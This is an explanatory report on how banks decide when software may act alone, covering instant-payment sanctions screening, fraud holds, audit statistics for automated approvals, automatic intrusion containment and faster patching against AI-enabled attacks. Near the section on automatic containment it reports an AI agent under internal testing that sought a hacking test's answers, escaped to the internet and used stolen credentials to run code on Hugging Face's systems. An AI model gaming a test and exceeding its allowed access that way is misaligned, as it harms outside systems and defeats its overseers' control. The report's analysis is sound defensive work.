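The EU kept its ten-second deadline for instant transfers but replaced asset-freeze checks during each transfer with the daily customer screening described earlier. Banks must also screen their customers immediately whenever the EU adds or amends a listing. Since the payer's bank and the payee's bank both have this duty, the screening should cover both the payer and the payee.

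The change covers only asset freezes and bans on making funds available to a listed person. Banks may still check transfers during the ten seconds to comply with other kinds of sanctions or with money-laundering law, and if one of those checks raises a doubt, they again have no time to resolve it.

Moving the check also means that if a bank's customer screening fails, as Starling's did for more than five years, no check during the transfer will reveal that its customer is on the list. The law firm HFW points out in *SEPA and instant payments sanctions compliance* that EU sanctions laws give banks no express defence if a forbidden payment gets through for lack of transfer screening, although a bank that followed the new rules could argue that it had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach. The European Commission must report by October 2028 on how well the new screening prevents needless obstacles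 to payments. Until then, banks must tell their national authorities each year what share of transfers they reject because of these asset freezes.

The regulation also moves a fraud check to before the customer authorises a transfer, when his bank must tell him whether the payee's name matches the account number. The ten seconds haven't started yet, so he can take as long as he likes to think about a mismatch. As the reviewer, the customer knows whom he meant to pay, which no analyst does. But a thief on the telephone can tell him to ignore the warning, and the bank is not allowed to use the check to stop him from going ahead.

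### What holds cost honest customers

Nobody has published how often UK banks use the longer delay or how many of the delayed payments turn out to be legitimate. The Treasury told Parliament that it leaves the use of the power to banks and doesn't collect data on it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Payments*. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) drew on evidence gathered from banks for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), but that evidence included no comparable data on how many payments banks held, how many of those were false alarms or how long customers waited.

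The evidence Frontier Economics gathered was mostly descriptive. Banks reported more warnings, questions, delays and freezes, mainly for riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency firms or abroad. One bank said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it had held more payments at first but had since become quicker at resolving them and stopped fewer genuine ones. Some banks worried most about delays to business payments, which can hold up wages, supplies or a property purchase. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays. That is mildly reassuring, though many people who wait two days for a payment will not complain formally.

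The compensation rule leaves most of this harm with the customer. A bank that uses the longer delay must cover any charges and interest that the customer owes as a result, even if it never sends the payment. The FCA reads this narrowly, so the bank would have to cover a late fee on the customer's credit card, for example, but not the profit on an investment that the customer was too late to make. A bank therefore has less reason to avoid unnecessary delays than if it had to pay for all the harm.

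UK losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a thief deceives the customer into sending the money, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. This figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) and covers scams that victims reported within six months. Frontier Economics attributes the fall in large part to the requirement that banks reimburse victims, which began on 7 October 2024. It did not evaluate the rules on delaying payments, which started 23 days later, so any effect they had is mixed into the same figures. Banks may also have responded to the reimbursement rule by holding payments, since a bank that has to refund a victim has more to gain from stopping the payment.

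A larger figure is even less useful for judging holds. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take. That figure includes fraud stopped by any kind of control, and it covers only unauthorised fraud, in which the customer didn't make the payment. The UK's longer delay exists for payments that the customer did authorise.

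Some scams also last much longer than any hold. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance. A four-day delay may not convince a victim that they are being scammed, although each payment gives the bank another chance to try. Holding too many payments could make each attempt less effective. PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* warns that customers who see poorly targeted warnings get tired of them and click through out of habit.

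The missing figures would make a large difference to the answer. Suppose a bank holds payments of £2,000 and its analysts stop 55% of the fraudulent ones, as Zeimarani and colleagues assume for scams of this kind. If one in 20 held payments is fraudulent, each hold prevents £55 of theft on average (0.05 × 0.55 × £2,000). Before counting staff time and wrong refusals, the hold is worthwhile if the delay costs an honest customer less than about £58. If only one in 200 is fraudulent, the limit falls to about £5.50, which a single late fee could exceed. A bank can work out what share of held payments were fraudulent from its own records, but it would have to ask the customers it delayed to estimate what the delay cost them.

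## The evidence needed before a machine may decide alone

Analysts can review only a limited number of held payments, so banks have good reason to let software settle as many cases as possible without them. Before a bank allows this, it should know how often the software's own approvals and blocks are wrong, which a test of the model's accuracy may not measure.

### Accuracy and authority

Banks often measure a fraud model by how well it ranks cases, for example by its AUC. If fraud became ten times as common overnight but fraudulent payments still got the same range of scores, the AUC would stay the same. But software that approves every payment that scores below a fixed threshold would let through about ten times as much fraud.

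*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) treats authority to act as separate from accuracy. A score ranks cases, but it doesn't show whether the bank has recent, representative evidence that acting on the score is safe. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on models similarly notes that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

An organisation can also give a capable system less authority than it could handle. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an AI agent that could run long data-processing jobs by itself. Its operators still required a person to approve consequential actions, because one badly chosen job could corrupt other data.

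### Late answers and missing answers

To count a model's mistakes, a bank needs labels, the eventual findings on whether each transaction was fraudulent. Labels arrive late because somebody has to notice the fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real card system. Only 1% of the compromised cards had been blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though most were blocked within a week to ten days. The payment company Stripe allowed 60 days for disputes to come in, according to Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*.

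A bank often can't tell whether its software was right to block a payment. If the software approves a fraudulent payment, the victim will probably complain, but if it blocks a payment, nobody sees what would have happened. Complaints about blocked payments are an unreliable guide, because thieves may complain too and many honest customers pay another way instead. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model trained on eBay's transactions. The data included 2.06 million approved transactions with labels showing whether they were fraudulent, and 3.91 million blocked ones without labels.

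These gaps also make later models worse. Manapat describes retraining a fraud model after a year, with the same method and amount of data, and getting much worse results. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but the main cause was that the first model had blocked much of the fraud that the second needed in its training data.

Staff investigations alone don't provide enough evidence. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that investigators can quickly label only a few transactions, and they choose the riskiest. The error rate in those cases is a poor guide to the error rate among the ordinary payments that software approves.

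A bank can try to estimate the missing labels instead. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) matched blocked transactions with allowed ones that had similar predicted risk, and used the outcomes of the allowed ones. In a test on public card data, this method estimated the share of fraud among 100 blocked transactions to within about three percentage points on average. But in simulations where the statistical model had the wrong form, ranges meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so only about 76% of the time. The method is cheap, but it needs allowed transactions that resemble the blocked ones, and the most suspicious payments may have no match.

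### Letting chance choose

A randomised audit is a check of automated decisions chosen by chance, so that the sample represents them all. For blocked payments, it can mean releasing a few to see what happens. Manapat explains the arithmetic with invented figures, for a system that blocks scores above 50 but releases 5% of those payments at random:

| | Scores below 50 | Scores above 50 |
|---|---|---|
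| Transactions | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Released | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent among those released | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment in the right-hand column represents 20 payments, so the 4,000 frauds there represent 80,000. The blocking rule therefore catches about 89% of all fraud (80,000 of 90,000), and about a fifth of the payments it stops are legitimate. The company could not calculate either figure without the random releases.

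The company also lets 4,000 frauds through to learn this. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for such losses and spending most of it near the threshold, where the model is least certain. A payment released with a probability of one in ten counts as ten payments, and one released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000. Stripe found that a single payment of the second kind could sharply change its figures. If a thief tries the same card ten times, the attempts aren't independent evidence, so the company should release or block the whole series.

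### Why past audits can't guarantee present safety

Random selection makes an audit representative of the period it covers, but the bank wants to know the error rate on today's payments. Deng proves that no method can guarantee that rate from past labels and current scores alone.

The proof compares two possible worlds in which the bank has seen the same scores, audits and labels. Every payment that software is approving today is legitimate in the first world and fraudulent in the second, where no victim has complained yet. Any method that uses only what the bank has seen must make the same decision in both worlds, so its guarantee fails in the second. To rule out the second world, the bank has to assume something about how fast risk can change.

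The risk of blocking legitimate payments can change very fast. Qu and colleagues measured how eBay's existing model performed when set to catch 80% of the fraudulent money. In April 2026, 61% of the money it flagged was fraudulent, but in May only 19% was. A bank that had authorised automatic blocks on April's evidence would have been relying on a very misleading figure by May.

### Deng's test, step by step

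Deng calls the method freshness-constrained audit capacity. The fraud model stays fixed, and in each period (a day, for example) the bank works out which of the model's scores software may act on alone.

1. The bank sets two error limits. α_A is the largest acceptable share of fraud among automatic approvals, and α_B is the largest acceptable share of legitimate payments among automatic blocks. They can differ because the two mistakes do different harm.
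2. It lists possible thresholds. Software would approve a payment if its score, *S*, is no higher than a lower threshold, λ_L, and block it if *S* is at least an upper threshold, λ_H.
3. It audits every payment with the same probability, *q*, and waits *d* periods for each result. For each possible threshold, *n* is the number of audits whose results have arrived, and *k* is the number that revealed an error.
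4. It calculates *U*, a cautious upper estimate of the error rate when the audited payments took place. The bank chooses δ, the chance it will accept of authorising something unsafe. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.
5. It adds an allowance for age. *L* is the most that the bank assumes the error rate can rise in one period, and *g* is the average age of the audited payments in periods, so the allowance is *L* × *g*.
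6. Software may take the action only if *U* + *L* × *g* is no greater than the limit, α_A for approvals or α_B for blocks.
7. Of the thresholds that pass, the bank uses the highest λ_L and the lowest λ_H. People decide all the other payments. If no threshold passes for an action, software can't take that action in that period. If the two ranges overlap, software keeps the approvals and people decide the payments it would have blocked.

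To find *U*, Deng uses a measure of how surprising an observed error share *x* would be if the true rate were *p*:

kl(*x*, *p*) = *x* ln(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)).

*U* is the largest *p* for which *n* × kl(*k*/*n*, *p*) equals ln(1/δ). If the true error rate were higher than *U*, the probability of finding *k* or fewer errors in the audit would be less than δ, so we can rule out higher rates at the chosen confidence.

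The bank must choose *L* and the period to audit before it looks at the errors. Otherwise it could keep adjusting both until the software passed.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose a bank tests one threshold once, with a 1% limit and 95% confidence, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, each audit would come back clean with a probability of 0.99, and *n* audits in a row would do so with a probability of 0.99 to the power *n*. The bank needs this to be at most 0.05, so

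*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1,

or 299 audits. If the age of the evidence uses up 0.3 percentage points of the limit, only 0.7 points remain, and

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.993) = 426.5,

or 427 audits. If the allowance for age uses up the whole 1%, no number of audits is enough. A single error also makes a large difference. With fresh evidence and one error, Deng's formula requires about 570 audits instead of 299.

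Testing many thresholds takes more evidence because some unsafe ones will pass by luck. If a bank tests 100 unsafe thresholds and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. The same thing happens if it repeats a test every day. Deng therefore divides δ among all the tests. A test on date number *t*, with *J* possible thresholds for the action, gets

6δ / (π² × *t*² × 2*J*).

The 2 is there because software can take two actions. The shares for all dates add up to no more than δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on adds up to π²/6. With 40 possible thresholds, a 1% limit and no errors, this gives:

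| Test | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| One threshold, tested once, with fresh evidence | 299 |
| The same, with 0.3 points of the limit used up by age | 427 |
| 40 thresholds on the first date, with fresh evidence | 784 |
| 40 thresholds on the 30th date, with fresh evidence | 1,461 |

A 1% limit is far too loose for most bank payments. At the very large bank in the earlier example, only 1 payment in 10,000 was fraudulent, so software that approved everything would pass. After the fraud model has flagged 90% of the fraud, about 1 in 100,000 of the remaining payments is fraudulent. To show with 95% confidence that the fraudulent share is below 1 in 50,000, the bank would need to audit about 150,000 of these payments and find no fraud. At five minutes each, that is about two weeks' work for all 130 of its analysts, and they would probably find at least one fraud and need to continue. Labeling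 approvals from victims' complaints takes much less work, but complaints come late and some victims never complain.

### The cost of auditing a block

When a bank audits an automatic approval, the payment goes ahead anyway, so the audit takes only the analyst's time. Auditing a block is harder. An analyst can ring the customer while the payment stays blocked, but a customer who trusts the thief will say the payment is fine, so the surest way to find out whether it is fraudulent is to release it.

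With a 5% limit on false blocks, one test at 95% confidence needs at least 59 audits without an error, meaning that all 59 payments were fraudulent. If the bank released them and each was a Pix transfer of R$2,000, thieves would take up to R$118,000. A bank that did this deliberately should refund the victims, but a refund wouldn't repair the distress some of them would suffer. Tocker notes that rules or the product itself often make such experiments impossible. For example, a bank can't send money to a person under sanctions to check whether its screening was right.

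Banks will usually have much better evidence for automatic approvals than for automatic blocks. This is a problem because they rely on blocks to stop fraud when there is no time for review. A bank may reasonably block a payment on weaker evidence if it can release it quickly once the customer objects, but it shouldn't claim to know its rate of false blocks.

### Results with simulated audits

Deng tested the method on three public datasets of past transactions: online purchases (IEEE-CIS), two days of European card payments (ULB-Worldline) and Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++). Deng simulated the audits by hiding the datasets' existing labels and revealing a random share of them after a delay of three periods. The audit rate was 10% for the online purchases, 20% for the card payments and 30% for the Bitcoin transactions.

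| | Online purchases | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Decided by software, assuming no drift | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by people, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among automatic approvals | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |
| Decided by software if risk may rise by 1% of the limit per period | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
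| Decided by software if risk may rise by 2.5% of the limit per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The second and third rows add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the cases that software decides. For online purchases, people decided 15.6% of cases and audited a tenth of the other 84.4%. More auditing can reduce people's total work by letting software qualify to decide more cases, but only up to a point. In another set of runs on online purchases, people reviewed 27.0% of cases with a 5% audit rate, 23.2% with a 10% rate and 37.6% with a 30% rate.

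One decision from the online purchases shows how narrowly a threshold can pass. On the first test day, the simulated bank had 6,643 audit results with 85 errors, or 1.28%. After the correction for many thresholds, *U* was 1.906%, just inside the 2% limit. Software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 purchases, and 41 of the approved purchases (1.48%) were fraudulent. But the evidence was 15 days old on average. If the bank had allowed for a rise in risk of even 0.01 percentage points a day, this threshold would have failed, although a lower one might have passed.

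The high automation rates depend on assuming no drift. For online purchases, allowing for a rise in risk of 2.5% of the limit per period, or 0.05 percentage points a day, cuts automation from 84.4% to 5.4%. With an allowance of 10% of the limit per period, software could decide nothing in any of the three datasets. Deng tried to estimate a realistic allowance from earlier data, but there were too few audits to give a useful figure. The choice of this allowance, *L*, is therefore a judgement. When Deng simulated an error rate slightly above the limit and set the allowance to zero although risk was rising, the test authorised the unsafe action up to 99.96% of the time. Setting the allowance 50% too high nearly eliminated these mistakes, but the test then approved safe actions only 1.2% of the time, compared with 29.5% with the correct allowance.

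The simulated delays were also short. Three periods meant three days for online purchases and three hours for card payments, whereas 70% of the compromised cards in the 2022 study were still unblocked after a day. An analyst who investigates immediately might produce a label in three hours, but complaints won't. With a 10% audit rate, increasing the delay from zero to seven hours reduced the share of card periods in which any automatic action qualified from 25.4% to 2.9%.

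Automatic blocking qualified only for the Bitcoin transactions. For the two kinds of payment closest to a bank's, the evidence supported approvals alone.

Deng also compared a simpler method that set its thresholds once, from earlier audits. It automated 81.9%, 88.6% and 86.6% of cases and kept overall fraud among its approvals within the limit in all three datasets. On card payments and Bitcoin, Deng's method therefore gave people more work without preventing a breach of the overall limit. The extra work would be worth it if risk rose in a way that fixed thresholds missed, but these data don't show how often that happens.

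For a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications, Deng had predicted that automation would stop when the allowance reached 10% of the limit per period, but software still decided 99.2% of cases. Deng concludes that no single allowance works as an alarm for every use. The limit also seems to have been too generous. Only 1.3% of the applications in the test period were fraudulent, so a bank that approved every one would have met the 2% limit.

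### Sudden attacks and rare large losses

An allowance that grows steadily as the evidence ages suits gradual change, but thieves can change tactics in an afternoon. Once they discover which payments the software approves, they have good reason to send more of that kind.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, found such a jump in nine weeks of payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Their sample contained 90 frauds in the seventh week and 235 in the eighth, of which 206 came from one coordinated attack. A conventional model retrained during the test caught only 9.2 percentage points more of the attack than the same model without retraining, and both missed much of it. An AI agent that compared each payment with the customer's recent behaviour caught 41.7 points more than the model without retraining. But labels in this test became usable only after two weeks, a delay that would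 have hampered the bank's audits as it did the retrained model.

A bank could set *L* high enough to cover a jump like this, but then software would probably never qualify. A better approach is to use audits for gradual change and faster signals, such as a surge of payments to new accounts, to suspend automatic approval. Limits enforced while the system is running can also cap the damage before anyone understands the attack.

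Large losses need separate treatment because Deng's test counts errors regardless of size. Suppose software approves 10,000 payments and ten are fraudulent. The error rate is 0.1% whether each fraud is for €50 or one of them is for €40 million. In Deng's card data, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments, but in the Bitcoin data, fraud's share of the money was less than a twentieth of its share of the transactions.

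Auditing more payments at random is a poor way to find a rare disaster. If one approval in 10,000 is disastrous, 299 random audits have only a 3% chance of including one. A bank can instead send all payments above a certain amount for human review and test the software separately on smaller ones. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar principle for AI agents, that an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement should not be approved, however good its average performance is.

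### Running in parallel, then expanding in stages

Many organisations use a simpler procedure, in which they run the new model alongside the existing system without letting the new model act, and compare the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this shadow mode and distinguishes it from a limited trial in which the new model decides some cases.

Shadow mode puts no customer at risk, and it can reveal some false blocks that Deng's method would find only by releasing payments. What the bank learns depends on what the existing system did:

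| Existing system | New model would have | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Released the payment | Released it | Whether both missed a fraud, if the victim complains |
| Released the payment | Blocked it | Whether the new model's block would have been right |
| Blocked the payment | Released it | Usually nothing |
| Blocked the payment | Blocked it | Usually nothing |

The most dangerous disagreements are over payments that the new model would release and the old system blocks. Shadow mode, which records the new model's decisions without acting on them, can't show how many of these payments are fraudulent. Thieves also have no reason to adapt to a model that doesn't affect them, so its performance may fall once its decisions take effect.

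The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, argues against parallel running for money-laundering models. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, it describes the practice as a holdover from when testing tools were weaker, and prefers tests on past data. It argues that a new model should find different cases from the old one, so a bank learns little by checking whether they agree. The group also thinks an imperfect model may be worth using if it finds crime that the bank would otherwise miss. Both arguments are reasonable for a model that raises alerts for investigators, but weaker for software that blocks payments by itself, because nobody reviews its mistakes before they affect customers, and past data have the same missing labels.

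After shadow mode, a bank can expand the software's powers in stages. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, recommends starting with the actions that the organisation understands best. It would extend automatic control only after staff understand why the software's decisions differ from existing practice, how much review work those decisions create and how to handle incidents. Hsu and colleagues, who rank actions by how easily someone can reverse them, class placing a hold or blocking a card as partly reversible and moving funds as irreversible. A bank might therefore let an agent place holds long before it lets one move funds.

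A bank that expands software's authority in stages must still decide how much evidence each stage needs, and it can easily mistake a month without reported problems for proof. It can use Deng's arithmetic to calculate the amount. Suppose software has released payments below €100 for three months, and 299 random audits have found no fraud. That supports a 1% limit for payments below €100, if the bank accepts that risk hasn't risen since. The result doesn't extend to payments of €1,000, which attract different thieves. The Federal Reserve's guidance likewise recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

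A machine's permission to decide alone should also expire. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) proposes a written mandate that names who may act, which acts are allowed, how much money is at stake, which version of the rules applies and how long the permission lasts. Any material change in the evidence or the authority would require a new approval. Hsu and colleagues would cancel or narrow an agent's approval when its model, tools or access change. Neither proposal has results from banks. When a permission lapses, the software's cases go back to people, so the bank needs enough trained analysts to take them.

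## Automatic response to intruders and urgent software repairs

Before a bank lets software approve payments alone, it can audit hundreds of similar payments, but it may have no past intrusions into its payment servers to study. So when it lets software act against an intrusion, it has to rely more on choosing actions that do little harm if they are mistaken, and on agreeing beforehand when the software may take them.

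### From the first alert to recovery

Take again the intruder who signs in with a password that an employee typed into a fake login page. Banks organise their response in different ways, but people traditionally make a decision at each of these steps:

1. Monitoring software raises an alert because the employee's account has signed in from an unfamiliar computer. An analyst decides whether this is an intruder or an employee with a new laptop.
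2. If it looks real, an incident manager decides how serious it is and whom to call.
3. The incident manager decides whether to contain the intruder at once or watch for a while to learn more. If containment would interrupt a service such as payments, the head of that service usually has a say.
4. Investigators trace where else the intruder has been, and decide when they have found everything.
5. Technical staff change the stolen passwords, close the way in and choose which machines to rebuild.
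6. The security team and the heads of the affected services agree that it is safe to reconnect.

Suppose the alert arrives immediately, and judging it, escalating it and deciding on containment take ten minutes each. Containment then starts after 30 minutes, but the average intruder reaches another system in 29. Stealing data seems to take longer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites a 2026 report by Unit 42, a security company's research team, on more than 750 major incidents. The fastest attackers in that report took 72 minutes from first access to removing data.

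The case for automation is strongest for the initial containment of an attack. Tracing the intruder and rebuilding machines take hours or days, and reconnecting an infected machine too early can restart the attack, so a bank gains little by taking people out of those decisions.

### Which containment actions do the most harm

The table lists four common actions, from the least disruptive to the most.

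| Action | What it stops | How the bank undoes it | Harm if it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | The intruder's current connection, though anyone with the password can sign in again | The employee signs in again | A few minutes, perhaps some unsaved work |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins under that name | An administrator restores it | One employee can't work |
| Disconnect a laptop | Movement from that laptop to other machines | Staff check the laptop and reconnect it | One employee loses hours, perhaps a day |
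| Isolate a payment server | Access to the payment system through that server | Staff reconnect it and match interrupted payments against the books | Wages, rent and house purchases arrive late, and other banks wait for money |

This order is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it can change with the details of a case. For example, programs also have accounts, and disabling the one that the payment system uses could do as much damage as isolating the server.

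A bank can use some arithmetic to decide which actions to automate. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being a real intrusion, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to check it. Let *q* be the chance that a real intruder does damage *D* in those 15 minutes, and let *H* be the harm of interrupting an innocent user or service. If the analyst is always right, a real intrusion leads to the same interruption either way, so acting automatically is cheaper than waiting when

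*p* × *q* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

With invented but not absurd figures, this gives:

| Case | *H* | *D* | *q* | Act automatically if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | €500 | €1 million | 30% | 0.17% |
| Payment server | €5 million | €20 million | 30% | 45% |
| Payment server, faster intruder | €5 million | €20 million | 90% | 22% |
| Payment server, with someone who can decide in two minutes | €5 million | €20 million | 5% | 83% |

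The bank should accept up to 600 wrongful disconnections of the laptop for each real intruder, but it should require a roughly even chance that an attack on the payment server is real before isolating it. The case for letting software isolate the server is stronger when attackers are faster. It is also stronger when nobody is available to answer the phone, but a bank can arrange for someone to be available.

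### Approving the response before the attack

People can approve a response plan in advance, deciding the conditions under which software will act. A simple plan might apply when an ordinary employee's account signs in from an unfamiliar computer and then tries to open more than 20 servers within five minutes. The software would end the account's sessions, disable it, disconnect the computer and call the analyst on duty, who would have to confirm or undo these actions within 30 minutes. The plan would exclude payment servers and accounts that programs use.

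Someone other than the plan's author can approve it, and managers whose staff might lose the use of their laptops can object while nobody is under pressure. During the attack, the analyst is on the loop, since the software has already acted and she can reverse what it did. The bank can also test the plan easily by applying its conditions to last month's records and counting the employees it would have cut off. The bank can easily find and talk to these employees, unlike customers whose payments it has blocked.

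British industry guidance recommends a similar approach. It comes from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which financial firms and public authorities work together to keep services running. According to FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026), firms should explore how to automate their first response and containment, and should design automated tools to "fail safely". They should also decide how much disruption to services they would accept to act quickly.

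If response software breaks down halfway, a laptop can safely stay disconnected until someone looks at it. A payment server causes harm for as long as it stays disconnected, so its plan needs different limits. Some banks already have a basis for setting them. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that UK regulators found that the most mature firms considered value and volume, as well as duration, when setting how much disruption they could tolerate. Such a bank might let software isolate a server at 3 a.m., when few payments are waiting, but not on the morning of payday.

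Banks don't seem to publish how fast their automatic containment works or how often it disconnects the wrong person. The nearest documented case occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models. Crisanto and colleagues describe how an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally tried to find the answers to a hacking test instead of solving it. The agent exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days.

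That is useful evidence that AI can speed up detection and investigation, but it doesn't show how quickly software could have contained the agent or how many innocent users the software would have cut off.

### What the latest attack tests show

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them. One of these simulations, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 14 to 20 hours to complete. Crisanto and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in three of ten. They also cite AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every 4.7 months. AISI's previous estimate was about eight months.

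The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

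AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More important for a bank, nobody was defending the network. The tests show that a model can get through a fairly secure network on its own, but not that it could do so before someone noticed and cut it off.

Defenders could greatly reduce an intruder's chance of success by raising the chance of containment at each step. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each step has the same independent chance of setting off an alert that leads to immediate containment. If that chance is 1%, about 72% of attacks succeed (0.99 to the power 32). At 5%, about 19% succeed, and at 10%, about 3.4% do.

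Cheap attacks weaken this protection. An attacker who succeeds 3.4% of the time has an even chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts, which would cost about $1,000 at $50 each. The bank would probably learn something from the first few failed attempts, so its real odds should be better than even.

In its fastest run, the model took five hours to complete the whole attack. An intruder could steal something valuable long before then, so a bank may have much less than five hours to respond.

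A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), suggests that models may have improved more at breaking in than at hiding. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but could not break into fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score reflects how well a model avoids detection, quick containment may be as useful against the newer model as against the older one.

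Evidence from real attacks also supports using ordinary defences. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government agencies. Crisanto and colleagues cite an investigation that found AI had cut days or weeks of work to hours. But standard measures, such as installing patches, changing passwords and dividing networks, could have dealt with many of the flaws the attacker used.

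### Finding flaws faster than banks can fix them

Software repairs have their own time limit, which starts before any intruder gets in. After the software's maker writes a patch, each bank has to assess it, test it, schedule its installation and check that it worked. Ordinary change approval was fast enough for this when attackers also needed weeks to exploit a flaw.

Two delays used to protect banks. Researchers who found a serious software flaw often gave the maker up to 90 days to fix it before telling the public, and attackers then needed time to turn the published flaw into a working attack. Both delays are shrinking, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Even a patch can help attackers because it shows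 which code was faulty, and AI models can use it to work out an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it yet. In the worst case, the attack is ready before the bank has tested the patch.

Estimates differ on how much time remains to repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. Crisanto and colleagues say the time between discovery and exploitation has fallen "from weeks to minutes". The ESRB cites reports that models compress the entire sequence into much less than a day. According to a passage quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, models can write an attack in minutes or hours, compared with days or weeks for human experts. UK regulators speak of hours or days, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). These estimates cover different parts of the process and none is specific to banks, but installing patches once a month is too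 slow by any of them.

Organisations were already falling behind on software repairs. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by Crisanto and colleagues, attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and with stolen credentials in 13%. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency had classed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

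Not every software flaw needs urgent repair. In a test on 898 known flaws, Claude Mythos Preview produced a working attack for 157, or 17%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 15. A bank might reasonably repair the easily exploited flaws first, but a model can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. In a September 2026 review by the FCA, several firms said they now paid more attention to the disruption a whole attack route could cause than to the severity of individual flaws.

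The firms also told the FCA that AI was finding flaws faster than they could respond. Experts rejected many of the models' findings, but the genuine ones still strained the staff who test and install repairs. The FCA was summarising the firms' accounts and did not measure their backlogs or introduce new rules. The law firm Linklaters still expects supervisors to start asking firms similar questions.

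A backlog of urgent repairs can grow quickly. Suppose a bank can test and install 40 a week and usually needs 30. If AI doubles the number needed to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 repairs are waiting, and a new one will wait five weeks unless the bank prioritizes it. Finding still more flaws would help this bank only if doing so greatly improved its choice of what to repair first.

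A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that software repair times may have to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases hours. To make this possible, CMORG recommends that banks agree emergency repair routes in advance and use temporary protections when they can't install a patch immediately. For example, a bank could block outside access to a faulty service while staff test the patch.

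Euro-area supervisors have asked for similar preparations. In a letter titled *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the chair of the ECB's supervisory board gave the heads of the largest banks until 31 October 2026 to submit plans that included faster patching, and advised them to start with systems exposed to the internet. To free up staff for this, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk by five months.

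### The update that crashed 8.5 million machines

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world at once. The update, which contained new instructions for detecting attacks, made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

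No attacker was involved. The software had deep access to every machine so that it could protect them, and automatic containment needs much the same access.

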